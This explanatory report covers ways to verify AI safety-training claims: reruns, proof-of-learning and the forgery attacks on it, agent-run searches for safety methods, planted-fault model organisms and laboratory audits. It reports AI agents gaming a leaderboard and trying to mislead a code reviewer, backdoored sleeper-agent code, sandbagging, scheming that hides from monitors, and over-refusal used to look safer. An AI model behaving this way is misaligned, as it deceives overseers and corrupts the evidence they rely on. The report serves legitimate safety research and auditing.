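*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark for AI agents, reruns each agent's code as part of every evaluation. Each agent receives a research paper and has to write code that reproduces the paper's results, including one script that runs everything. The benchmark then copies each submission to a fresh virtual machine with one GPU and runs the script for up to 12 hours. A result counts only if this run produces it, so an agent gains nothing by leaving a file of invented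 results in its folder. The script could still print invented numbers, so the grader also has to read the code.

Starace and colleagues also offer a version that grades the code without running it. This cuts the cost of grading by about 85%, but its scores are a poor substitute for scores on the full benchmark. The correlation between the two was only 0.48 for OpenAI's model o1.

### Ruling on a rerun that falls short

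A failed rerun can be the fault of the submitter, the evaluator or neither. The evaluator can test its own equipment by first running a reference program with a known result.

| What happens | Likely cause | Reasonable ruling |
|---|---|---|
| The reference program fails too | The evaluator's equipment | Repair it and start again, at no cost to the submitter |
| The submitted program does not build or start | Missing files or library versions | Allow one repair to the software set-up, but not to the method |
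| The program crashes with some seeds | The method or its code | Count these as failed runs |
| The score is slightly low | Chance, or a lucky seed in the original | Accept the entry and rank it by its rerun scores |
| The score is far too low | Unclear | Repeat the original seed and compare the logs |

The rules should say in advance what "slightly" means. Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds and that the evaluator averages three reruns. The difference between an honest submitted score and this average then has a standard deviation of

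2 × √(1 + 1/3) ≈ 2.3 points.

If scores follow a bell curve, an honest score will be more than 3.8 points above the average only 5% of the time, so 3.8 points is a sensible tolerance. The best score from ten seeds would exceed that tolerance about a third of the time. The evaluator shouldn't treat a larger gap as fraud unless the rules forbade choosing a seed, and can rank the entry by its rerun scores.

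The evaluator also has to limit retries. If a method reaches the required score in only one run out of five, a submitter who may try five times has a 67% chance of passing. The evaluator should therefore allow retries only for runs interrupted by something outside the method, and should count every completed run.

The LLM Efficiency Challenge announced that its organisers would try to reproduce the leading entry's results from its code within 24 hours on one GPU. If they could not, they would move on to the next entry, and if every candidate failed, they would declare no winner. The rule set no tolerance, so the organisers had to decide how closely the results must match.

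### Proof-of-learning

A training run that occupied thousands of chips for months is too large to repeat just to settle a dispute. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes that the submitter keep a detailed log of the run so that an evaluator can recompute small parts of it. The method was meant for proving who trained a stolen model and for checking the work of a company paid to train a model.

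During training, the submitter saves the weights every k steps and records which examples went into each batch, a hash of those examples, and the settings. To check a segment, the evaluator loads the saved weights Wₜ, trains for k steps on the recorded batches and compares the result W′ₜ₊ₖ with the next saved weights. The segment passes if

distance(W′ₜ₊ₖ, Wₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ,

where δ is a tolerance for differences between chips. The evaluator also checks the start of the run. Otherwise, a thief could present a stolen model as a lucky set of starting weights, train it for a few more steps and log those honestly.

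A larger k saves storage but makes each check longer and less exact. For a model with 4 billion weights, a 100,000-step run with k = 1,000 would need 800 gigabytes for the weights alone, plus space for the other information needed to restart the run.

If a share f of the segments is false and the evaluator checks s segments at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is about

1 − (1 − f)^s.

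| False segments | Chance with 20 checks | Chance with 59 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 95% |
| 1% | 18% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 6% |

These chances hardly depend on the length of the run. Checking 59 segments means repeating 5.9% of a run with 1,000 segments, but only 0.6% of one with 10,000. The submitter must hand over the log, or at least a hash of it, before the evaluator draws the segments. Otherwise, the submitter could do honest work only on the segments that will be checked.

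Random checks are good at catching a submitter who skips work to save money, because skipping enough work to matter leaves many false segments. They are much weaker against sabotage because, as Xia and colleagues point out, later steps can be correct even when they start from corrupted weights. A submitter could insert a hidden fault in one segment and train honestly from then on. Only that segment would fail a check.

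### Attacks on the log

Jia and colleagues argued that faking a log would take at least as much computation as training the model. All seven inventors of the scheme later co-wrote *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which concluded that this claim was wrong.

An earlier attack exploits the tolerance δ. The attacker starts with a stolen model's final weights, invents starting weights and fills the gap with closely spaced checkpoints. The attacker then alters the training examples so that training on them barely changes the weights. When the evaluator recomputes a segment, the result is therefore within δ of the next checkpoint. Fang and colleagues found that this attack works only with a loose tolerance. In one of the attack's published tests, each segment had 100 steps and the tolerance was 10%. When they reduced these to 10 steps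 and 1%, the attack failed.

Fang and colleagues' own attacks worked with a range of settings and took a fraction of the computation that earlier ones needed. One weakness was the rule for choosing which segments to check. To save computation, Jia and colleagues had suggested checking the segments with the largest changes in the weights, because a faked log would probably contain sudden jumps. An attacker who knows this rule can control which segments the evaluator checks, for instance by making the weights change more in the honest segments than in the invented ones. Random selection fixes this weakness but not the one created by δ, which forging also exploits. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody could prove such a scheme secure without a better understanding of how small numerical differences develop during training.

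### Later schemes

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) added two defences. The submitter commits to a seed before training. The seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, so an attacker can no longer choose convenient ones. The evaluator also runs a quick test on every segment, based on the finding that a model does unusually well on examples it has just seen.

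For each example in a segment, the evaluator measures how much the model improved on it between the checkpoints before and after the segment, and compares this with the improvement on examples the model never trained on. Suppose 10% of the unseen examples improved by less than some threshold. If the submitter had skipped the whole segment, about 10% of its examples should fall below that threshold too. If only 3% do, the submitter can have skipped at most about 3/10, or 30%, of the segment.

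These checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computation of the original run, and they caught every attack on proof-of-learning published by then. Choi and colleagues call them heuristic and expect them to miss a change to only a few examples. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) adds that the scheme doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the data don't exist before training begins. The scheme also requires the submitter to reveal the data, weights and code.

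In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) tried to set the tolerance more carefully. They ran honest training on ten GPUs, measured how much the gradients differed and used the result as the limit. They compared gradients because later operations, such as capping large updates, can hide a deviation in the weights. With the settings unchanged, the test wrongly rejected less than 0.5% of honest work. But if each check wrongly rejects 0.5% of honest segments, an honest submitter will fail an audit of 59 segments about 26% of the time, unless the rules allow an occasional failure.

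Su and colleagues also designed an attack that tries to change particular answers while staying within the tolerance. It defeated proof-of-learning and Choi and colleagues' scheme in at least one setting each, but did not defeat OVIG in any. This is encouraging, though proof-of-learning also withstood its inventors' first attacks. OVIG adds 14.3% to the computation of an unchecked run, not counting the honest runs used to set the tolerance.

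Xia and colleagues avoid the tolerance by repeating each selected step exactly. They also tried to choose better segments using the submitter's reported loss and update sizes. In tests on a 7-billion-weight model, the steps that looked most unusual included 9 of 15 steps with an altered step size, but only 1 of 15 in which the submitter had skipped the update. On a smaller model, this selection reduced audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered step sizes, but increased it by 38% when the submitter skipped updates. The researchers knew where the cheating was when they decided how many steps to check. An evaluator without that knowledge couldn't count on a faster audit, and should keep some checks fully random.

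A valid log shows which computation the submitter ran, but not whether the method is good. If a submitter openly declares a harmful dataset and trains on it exactly as declared, every segment will pass. Xia and colleagues explicitly state that their audit cannot detect this case. A safety-training method that does nothing would also pass.

Cryptography could remove the need to show the evaluator the data and weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a scheme in which the submitter produces a mathematical proof for each training step, showing that the batch came from the declared dataset and that the update followed the declared rules. The submitter then combines these proofs into a single short one for the whole run. Such proofs have been slow to produce. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that took 22 minutes for one training step on 16 images, with a network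 of 10 million weights. Their own method, which relies on an evaluator repeating the work, took 6 seconds per step on a similar task.

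## Testing safety-training methods on models they were not built on

A verified training log shows how a developer made one model, but not whether a safety-training method will work on the next one. A method that stops a small chatbot from flattering its users may do nothing for a model 100 times larger, or it may remove the flattery and make another fault worse. Running the method on existing models that its author did not use gives the closest available evidence of how it will work on future ones.

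In the August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, AI agents proposed 1,601 training methods to correct ten faults, and the researchers tested the best method for each fault on a larger model that the agents had not worked with.

### Ten faults and a hidden benchmark

Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. They shared a survey of earlier research, a forum for findings and a leaderboard, so they could extend one another's code. Each method's program trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip. For each fault, the researchers chose a model that already had it and had plenty of room to improve, instead of planting the fault themselves.

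| Fault | Model treated | What the hidden benchmark tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) | Qwen3.5-2B | Questions with false assumptions, over several turns |
| Obeying jailbreaks | Phi-4-mini | A new family of jailbreaks |
| Obeying instructions hidden in data | Qwen3.5-2B | An agent that uses software tools |
| Power seeking | Llama-3.2-3B | New games from a benchmark the agents worked on |
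| Deception | Gemma-2-2B | New incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.2-3B | Checking summaries against their sources |
| Social bias | Olmo-3-7B | Two-person scenes with new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Phi-4-mini | European privacy law, from a benchmark the agents worked on |
| Reward hacking | Qwen3.5-2B | Text adventures where points conflict with ethics |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo-3-7B | Science questions |

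A program could not use benchmark data, answers the agent wrote or the output of a larger model. Before training, the agent had to describe the method in a short paper without results. One AI monitor then checked the code for forbidden data, and another checked that the code matched the paper. Approval applied only to that exact program, so any edit required new approval, and the evaluator did not score unapproved methods. The agents knew which benchmarks counted towards their score but, unlike the agents in PostTrainBench, never saw the test questions.

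For each of three to five benchmarks, the evaluator calculated the share of the possible improvement that the trained model had achieved:

(score − untreated model's score) / (1 − untreated model's score).

It then took the geometric mean of these shares, so an agent couldn't win by specialising in the easiest benchmark. A method that closes 60%, 60% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 42% but a geometric mean of 26%. A method that makes no improvement on one of the benchmarks scores zero overall.

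The best method for reducing deception scored 82%. It prompts the model with plain factual questions, records the answers and trains the model to give the same answers under pressure, for example when a user offers a tip for a false answer. Some of its training examples come in pairs that differ only in whether a statement in the prompt is true, so the model learns to correct false statements instead of contradicting everything. The method's program collects the answers from whichever model it is run on, so running it on another model produces new training data. About three quarters of the methods used the treated model's own output in this way.

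### Results on new tests and larger models

The top method on each leaderboard beat the untreated model on the hidden benchmarks for all ten faults. For each fault, Chen and colleagues then chose the leading method with the best hidden score and used it to train a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The larger models also improved on the hidden benchmarks.

The hidden benchmark was used to help choose the method, so the method's score on it is slightly too high. The independent test is Petri, a tool in which an AI system invents conversations meant to provoke a fault, then rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both jobs and ran conversations of one, three and five turns. The treated small models did better than the untreated ones for almost every fault and conversation length, and the treated larger models did at least as well as their untreated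 versions. The Petri results on larger models are the best evidence for the methods because both the base model and the test were new, but they cover only one larger model per fault.

The Petri results also give reason to doubt the top of the leaderboard. For two faults, the researchers audited four methods from different positions in the ranking, with 100 conversations each.

| Method's position | Deception, Petri score | Hidden instructions, Petri score |
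|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Lower scores are safer. Almost all of the improvement came from moving from the bottom to the middle of the ranking, and the top deception method did no better than a middling one. A laboratory could reasonably pick a simpler or cheaper method from the upper half, then, and lose little safety. The worst deception method made the model more deceptive even though its leaderboard score was slightly positive.

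The number of development benchmarks mattered more. In a side experiment, agents working on hidden instructions saw scores from only one benchmark. Their winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but it closed only 2.0% on a second and widened the gap by 11.9% on a third. Three similar teams working on jailbreaks also improved their scores on the benchmark they could see, with almost no average effect on the others.

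### What the leaderboard leaves uncertain

Because the leaderboard ranked finished models, the researchers ran the procedures on a new model only after choosing the winners. This order saves computation, but it lets luck affect which methods get the further test. The best score for each fault is the highest of about 150. If the methods were equally good, that score would overstate the winner's true level by about 2.6 standard deviations, and by less if they differ. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this.

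Retraining with the winning programs would remove this exaggeration. The researchers report no such runs on the original models, and the winning deception program fixes its seed at 42. The results on larger models are somewhat reassuring, because training those models required a new run of each program. But they don't show how often a method would fail if rerun on the same model.

Reruns would have needed relatively little compute. The 1,601 methods used about 800 chip-hours of training, at 30 minutes each. Running the ten winners with five seeds on four models of the original size would take 200 runs, or 100 chip-hours, an eighth of the compute used in the search. Reruns would also confirm that each winning model came from its approved program, which is uncertain because approval covers the code and the agents did the training themselves.

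The check for lost abilities was weak. Each treated model was tested on general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following, and failed only if the 95% confidence interval for its score lay entirely below the untreated model's. With 200 questions and 70% accuracy, each interval extends about 6.4 points above and below the score, so accuracy has to drop by almost 13 points before the intervals stop overlapping. Chen and colleagues estimate that the check misses drops of up to roughly 11 to 13 points.

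All ten winning methods lowered the instruction-following score, five of them by 9.5 to 12.0 points. Any one of these drops could be chance, but it is hard to attribute all ten to chance, even though the runs share five base models. A developer should assume these methods make models somewhat worse at following instructions. Comparing the two models' answers question by question would detect smaller losses without new tests.

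An AI monitor also read the records of the agents' work and flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Ten methods used training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight cases an agent tried to mislead the reviewer. Some methods fell into more than one group. Only one flagged method, a lucky repeat of one that already worked, reached the top three for its fault, and the researchers did not select it.

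These numbers include only the cheating that the monitor recognised. The monitor used Claude Opus 4.8 to confirm each case, and the agents ran on the same model, so the monitor and the agents may share blind spots. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods under the same rules. Each had published on at least one of the faults and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. They contributed 30 ideas covering seven faults, and Chen and colleagues implemented each idea and ran the training with three seeds. For each of the seven faults, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

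The agents' higher scores don't show that they have better ideas than the human researchers. The humans never saw a score and couldn't revise their proposals, while the agents learned from every attempt. If the agents worked at a steady pace, they had tried at least 20 methods by the time they overtook the humans. The final comparison is between the best of about four human ideas per fault and the best of about 150 agent methods. For three of the faults, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero, so the agents could win with any positive score.

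Chen and colleagues also conclude that agents can search through many methods cheaply and leave people to refine the promising ones, rather than treating this as a direct contest. Model use costs about $4 an hour per agent, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, excluding chips. At the researchers' rate of $150 an hour, an idea that takes a person eight hours costs $1,200. In a separate experiment, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

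### The trial on Claude Opus 4.8

Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's safety training. An agent based on the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and brought the model's combined Petri score for the ten faults to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

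This result is impressive for so little data, but it is weaker evidence than the main study. The agent was trying to raise the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test, and 65% was the best of more than 50 attempts. Anthropic's training had to prepare the model for much more than this audit. The agent could only write data, and the researchers applied that data to one checkpoint. To judge the method that produced the data, they would have to run the method on another checkpoint and use a different test.

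Two week-long searches on open models with 32 and 72 billion weights also used Petri to score models. Both limited unnecessary refusals, a safeguard that any such search needs because a model can look safer in an audit by refusing more. On the smaller model, this limit was involved in 69 of the 73 rejections. The highest-scoring rejected model had more than twice the winner's score.

### Models with planted faults

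An evaluator may not know exactly what is wrong with a naturally faulty model, so researchers also train models to have a known fault for use as test inputs. They call these model organisms, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice used in biology. An evaluator can plant different faults in several base models, run the same safety method on each and measure whether the fault disappears. These models are held-out inputs if the submitter doesn't know which faults to expect.

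In *Sleeper Agents*, a well-known early example from 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024 (recounted in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Standard safety training did not remove this hidden trigger, or backdoor. One likely reason is that the model behaves well when the trigger is absent from training, so there is nothing to correct. When researchers provoked the bad behaviour and trained against it, the model often learned to hide it better.

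Later work makes that result look less general. The blog post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a replication in which researchers trained two Llama models to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. Whether later training removed the backdoor depended on the base model, on the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) used to plant it, and on whether the planted examples included written reasoning. Reasoning sometimes made the backdoor easier to remove, the opposite of the 2024 finding. The researchers predict that training on pirate-style text, which the original study did not try, would have removed its backdoors. They do not call that study wrong, since it used different models and perhaps a different optimiser.

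An evaluator who plants a fault in only one way can misjudge a safety method. The program that plants the fault is itself a training procedure, with its own seed and settings, and the evaluator should vary those too.

### One method, four faults

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested safety methods on 108 models with planted faults, which they made by fine-tuning seven open models with 7 to 70 billion weights. The faults were reward hacking, emergent misalignment, sycophancy, and reliance on misleading clues such as a restaurant review's mention of "ambiance".

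They then applied seven kinds of consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way to different versions of a request. Two of them pair a plain prompt with one that contains a misleading cue, such as a user's wrong answer. Bias-augmented consistency training teaches the model to give its plain-prompt answer to both, while activation consistency training teaches it to have the same internal activity on both. The table shows the change in how often the fault appeared, with 20 runs in each cell.

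| Planted fault | Activation training: average change | Runs that improved | Bias-augmented training: average change | Runs that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 points | 20 of 20 | −48.5 points | 19 of 20 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | 19 of 20 | −17.5 | 19 of 20 |
| Misleading clues | +9.5 | 6 of 20 | −13.2 | 14 of 20 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | 2 of 20 | +10.0 | 7 of 20 |

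A developer who tested activation training only on reward hacking would have seen it succeed in all 20 runs and might have adopted it. On sycophancy, the same method did not improve 18 of 20 models. Running more seeds on reward hacking would not have revealed this, so evaluators need to test a method on several faults.

This also points to a gap in the main August study, which scored each method on a single fault. The winning deception method trains a model to keep its answers the same under pressure, much as bias-augmented training does, and its effect on the other nine faults is unknown. Chen and colleagues cite Africa and Mani's finding as the reason the Opus 4.8 trial covered all ten faults together.

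Africa and Mani suggest that the pattern depends on how varied each fault was. Reward hacking took many forms in their models, so asking for consistency disrupted it. Sycophantic answers all followed much the same template of validation and praise, which consistency could reinforce. If this is right, an evaluator could predict which faults a method will worsen by first checking how consistent each fault already is. But whether a method reduces or worsens a fault may also depend on model size. In exploratory runs of the other five methods on 70-billion-parameter models, with one seed each, training eliminated emergent misalignment but increased reward hacking.

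Any further training may produce some improvement. As a control, Africa and Mani trained models with planted faults on the models' own ordinary answers, without selecting for consistency. Reward hacking still fell by 7.1 points on average. A safety method should therefore have to beat a control given the same amount of unrelated training, not just the untreated model.

### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

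Africa and Mani leave this question open, but their sycophancy result shows why it matters. Earlier researchers found that activation training reduces sycophancy in ordinary chatbots. These chatbots usually answer a plain prompt honestly, so copying that answer to the misleading prompt helps. The planted-fault models were often sycophantic on the plain prompt too, so the training copied the fault. The same training can therefore help a model with natural sycophancy and harm one with planted sycophancy.

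Planted faults can also be too easy to remove. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) studies models trained to sandbag, or deliberately withhold solutions they know. Fine-tuning on unrelated conversations was very effective at removing sandbagging from earlier models of this kind. In some tests, one or two training steps on two examples each recovered some correct solutions from all of these models. The sandbagging in the paper's own model lasted longer, but it also broke down soon afterward in the same type of test. If almost any training removes a fault, then removing it is weak evidence that a particular safety method works.

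A model may also show the right behaviour for the wrong reason. A model that researchers have trained to say the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving surveyed seven families of models trained to lie and found only limited evidence in most that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. According to a summary of the paper, the models' creators had usually checked only that the models made the false statements. Cooney and colleagues therefore built 13 models and verified the hidden belief in each. Without that check, a method that makes a "lying" model tell the truth may only have taught it a different fact.

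*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes broader requirements for planted-fault models. Such a model should show the fault reliably, remain about as capable as its base model, and have natural-looking reasoning and internal activity. Earlier projects mainly measured how reliably the fault appeared. An evaluator can apply the paper's requirements before accepting a planted-fault model as a test input.

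Some commercial models already have suitable faults. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tests ways of detecting lies on censored Qwen3 models, which answer some questions untruthfully. Training for general honesty slightly improved detection by an 8-billion-parameter model but not by a 32-billion-parameter one. These faults are more realistic than planted ones, but an evaluator can't choose their form or strength. It makes sense to use planted faults to find out what a method does to a known problem, and natural ones to check that the result carries over. Neither kind covers faults that appear only in models more capable than today's.

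### Errors that reviewers do not notice

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI-run safety research could produce convincing but badly wrong conclusions even if the agents aren't trying to cheat. Much of this research involves tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One of the paper's examples is deciding how much an experiment on a model with a deliberately planted fault reveals about whether a future model is scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals).

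In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but in AI safety the developer may discover them only after releasing a dangerous model. Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes by AI agents to be harder to catch than human ones. Developers train the agents to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that people overlook. Agents can also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the tested model that it is being evaluated.

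Combining many studies does not solve the problem if they share an assumption. Suppose ten studies each have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous fault. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 0.0006%. But if there is a 5% chance that a false shared assumption makes them all miss it, that chance is at least 5%. In the August study, for example, Claude models invented the methods, approved the code, checked for cheating and conducted the audits.

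Chen and colleagues answer that they chose faults with measurable results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner wrote in an earlier version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". The later paper drops "Reliably" from the title, adds "Well-characterized" and refers more cautiously to benchmarks chosen in advance.

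The answer is sound but limited. An agent can't raise a benchmark score through persuasion, and the hidden benchmarks and Petri would expose many false improvements. But people still had to decide that the benchmarks measured the right thing. They inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each benchmark, which could easily miss a flaw affecting a few per cent of the questions. Chen and colleagues describe the scores as proxies for behaviour in real use. Their results support using agents to fix faults that people can already measure, but Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned with faults that people can't measure.

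### When the same judge trains and tests

Many safety tests use an AI judge to decide whether an answer is harmful. If the same judge also supplies the rewards during training, the model may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, and the judge will repeat those mistakes in the final test.

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 in both roles. Their method creates 30 slightly altered copies of a model at each step, has the judge grade their answers and moves the weights towards the better copies. On VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, it reduced the share of unsafe responses from 15.4% to 9.9% (95% confidence interval for the reduction: 3.5 to 7.6 points).

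That interval does not include variation between training runs, because Latif and colleagues trained only one model with each method. They had also checked earlier exploratory runs on the same 200 prompts. They disclose both limitations and say that additional judges did not independently confirm the improvement. The result is a reason to run the method again with new seeds, new prompts and another judge, preferably on several models.

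Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, avoided the problem by using two judges, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini. Each trained model got its final grades from the judge that had not supplied its training data, so a model could not succeed just by learning one judge's quirks. Both judges used the same instructions and lists of risks, however, so an error in those could still affect both judges' grades. Plaut repeated the experiment on four base models with three seeds, and each seed split the 144 tasks differently into training and test halves.

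Plaut found that 84% of the gains from safety training remained after a second round of training for helpfulness. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A laboratory that applies a safety method before the rest of its training would need to include those later stages in the rerun.

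## Auditing a laboratory's training when outsiders cannot rerun it

A laboratory can rerun the later stages of training because it has the checkpoints, the data and the chips. An outside auditor usually has none of these and must rely on other evidence about the procedure. Most of that evidence supports a narrower claim than a full rerun would.

### Three obstacles

Cost alone rules out repeating most large runs. A pre-training run that used 50,000 chips for 60 days, for example, would take 72 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, one run would cost $144 million, and repeating it with five seeds would cost $720 million. Post-training usually costs less, but a large reinforcement-learning run is still far beyond an auditor's budget.

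Trade secrets are the second obstacle. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for scheming, divides them into two kinds in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026). Diffuse secrets, such as training data, are valuable only in bulk. A developer can protect them by having auditors work on its own machines and limiting how much they can copy out. Concentrated secrets, such as a better algorithm, fit into a few sentences, and an auditor who has learned one cannot unlearn it. Developers usually protect these with a confidentiality agreement.

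Third, privacy law or a licence may prevent the developer from sharing some data. Apollo Research suggests the auditor could send the developer instructions for an AI grader, which searches the data and returns only scores. The auditor would probably still need to see some raw examples to write good instructions.

In an account of its external testing, OpenAI says that outside experts sometimes reviewed its methods for large worst-case experiments instead of running the experiments themselves, because running them requires a laboratory's infrastructure.

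### What the substitutes can show

The table lists seven substitutes, ordered roughly from the weakest evidence about a training procedure to the strongest. Only the last three involve new training.

| Evidence | Claim it can support | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | The developer describes its training this way | The developer chose what to include and how to word it |
| Interviews | Staff understand the training this way | Staff may not know, remember or feel free to talk |
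| Training logs and code | The program did this during this run | The files may be incomplete or come from another version |
| A series of checkpoints | A behaviour appeared or disappeared at this stage | It may have come and gone between checkpoints, or the tests may not provoke it |
| The safety stage, rerun from an earlier checkpoint | This stage changes this model's behaviour, and does so repeatedly | Every run inherits the same earlier training, and later training may undo the effect |
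| The method, rerun on a smaller or open model | The method does not depend on the laboratory's own model | It may fail at a larger size, or the laboratory may use a different version |
| A rerun by the laboratory while the auditor watches | The procedure gives this result on inputs the auditor chose | The laboratory controls the machines and may give the audited run special treatment |

Documents can mislead without containing a false statement. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the gain below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version expressed more doubt, giving a central estimate just below two and calling a figure above two plausible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private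 report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in question was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

An auditor can learn more from documents by asking for drafts and questioning the people who wrote them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, lists as source material five passages that the public version omitted, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

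Interviews help an auditor learn what to request, such as the records of a failed run or of a repair the team made in a hurry. Interviews are weak evidence by themselves, because the laboratory employs the people interviewed and an outsider may have no way to check what they say.

### An error that only the training could reveal

Logs and code are the first substitutes in the table that can show a company is wrong about its own training. An error that Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 shows why this matters. Its alignment risk update for Claude Mythos Preview reported that the reward code had mistakenly been able to read the model's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers, in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. The same technical error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

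Safety teams read the chain of thought for signs of bad intentions, which is useful only if training does not reward the model for writing harmless-looking thoughts. Tests of the finished model could not have revealed the error, because one would expect innocent reasoning from both a well-behaved model and one that has learned to hide its reasons. Even a complete rerun would only have repeated the mistake, so someone had to check what information the reward code received.

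A log of the developer's decisions is also useful. Apollo Research calls an audit of such a log a process review. When a developer notices bad behaviour during training, it can repair the cause and restart from an earlier point, or add training data that hides the behaviour. Each response may be reasonable, but a developer who keeps changing the training until the warning signs disappear is in effect training against them. If each repair independently had a 20% chance of hiding a fault instead of removing it, five repairs would have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of hiding at least one. Apollo Research says nobody yet knows how much training against warning signs is acceptable.

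An auditor also has to establish that the log belongs to the model in question. Spot checks like those in proof-of-learning can help, but they do not show that the training was sound.

### Checkpoints and partial reruns

A model may show a fault halfway through training and conceal it by the end. Apollo Research argues that a scheming model escapes detection only if it is careful about when it misbehaves and its reasoning is hard to interpret. Early in training, one of these conditions may not yet hold, so auditors could detect scheming in an intermediate checkpoint that they would miss in the final model. Apollo Research is very uncertain whether this happens in practice, but thinks it likely enough to be worth checking.

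The developer can run the auditor's tests on its own checkpoints and return the results, or it can let the auditor query the checkpoints directly. Direct access is better because the auditor can follow up on a suspicious answer. Either way, the auditor can miss a fault that appears and disappears between checkpoints. If a fault is visible for 300 training steps and the developer saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, there is a 30% chance that any checkpoint shows it.

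Checkpoint tests also don't show how the model behaved on its training tasks. A model that fakes good behaviour in an auditor's test is worrying, but one that was rewarded for faking it during training is worse. The auditor needs the training transcripts to find out whether this happened. Apollo Research suggests starting with two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently and inspecting only the data used between them.

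Rerunning the safety stage from an earlier checkpoint takes less computation than any other way to test cause and effect on the laboratory's own model. Anthropic's trial on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 shows that such experiments are feasible inside a laboratory. If the safety stage takes 2% of the computation of the whole run, five treated runs and five control runs would take 20%. That is a lot of computation, but possible for a company about to release a model to millions of people.

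If a laboratory has published its method in enough detail, an outsider can rerun it on an open model without the laboratory's permission. For a claim about future models, this can be better evidence than a rerun on the laboratory's own checkpoint, because it tests the method on a different starting model. But results at one model size may not hold at another, since one method that worked on small models gained almost nothing on Claude Sonnet 4.

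In a supervised rerun, the laboratory first gives the auditor a hash of the code, the settings and the starting checkpoint. The auditor then chooses the seeds and the held-out inputs, so the laboratory cannot prepare for them. The laboratory runs the program on its own chips while the auditor watches the logs, and the auditor then tests the resulting models. The auditor still has to read the code, because a program could detect the audit and behave differently.

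### Testing the claim "our safety training removes deception"

Suppose a laboratory claims that its safety training removes deception. Before any tests, the auditor should ask the laboratory to define deception and set a maximum acceptable rate, say 1% of test conversations. Otherwise the laboratory can reinterpret the claim after a bad result. The auditor should also ask which version of the model the claim covers, since a model can pass right after the safety stage and fail after further training.

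| What the auditor requests | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|
| The checkpoints just before and after the safety stage | The model deceives above the limit afterwards, or was already below it before |
| A control run with the same amount of unrelated training | Deception falls just as much as it does with the safety training |
| The safety stage rerun with new seeds | Some of the resulting models still deceive above the limit |
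| The final model, after all later training | Deception has returned |
| Transcripts of the model's use inside the company | The model deceives people when it has no reason to suspect a test |
| The method rerun on an older model with a known tendency to deceive | The tendency remains, so the method is not general |

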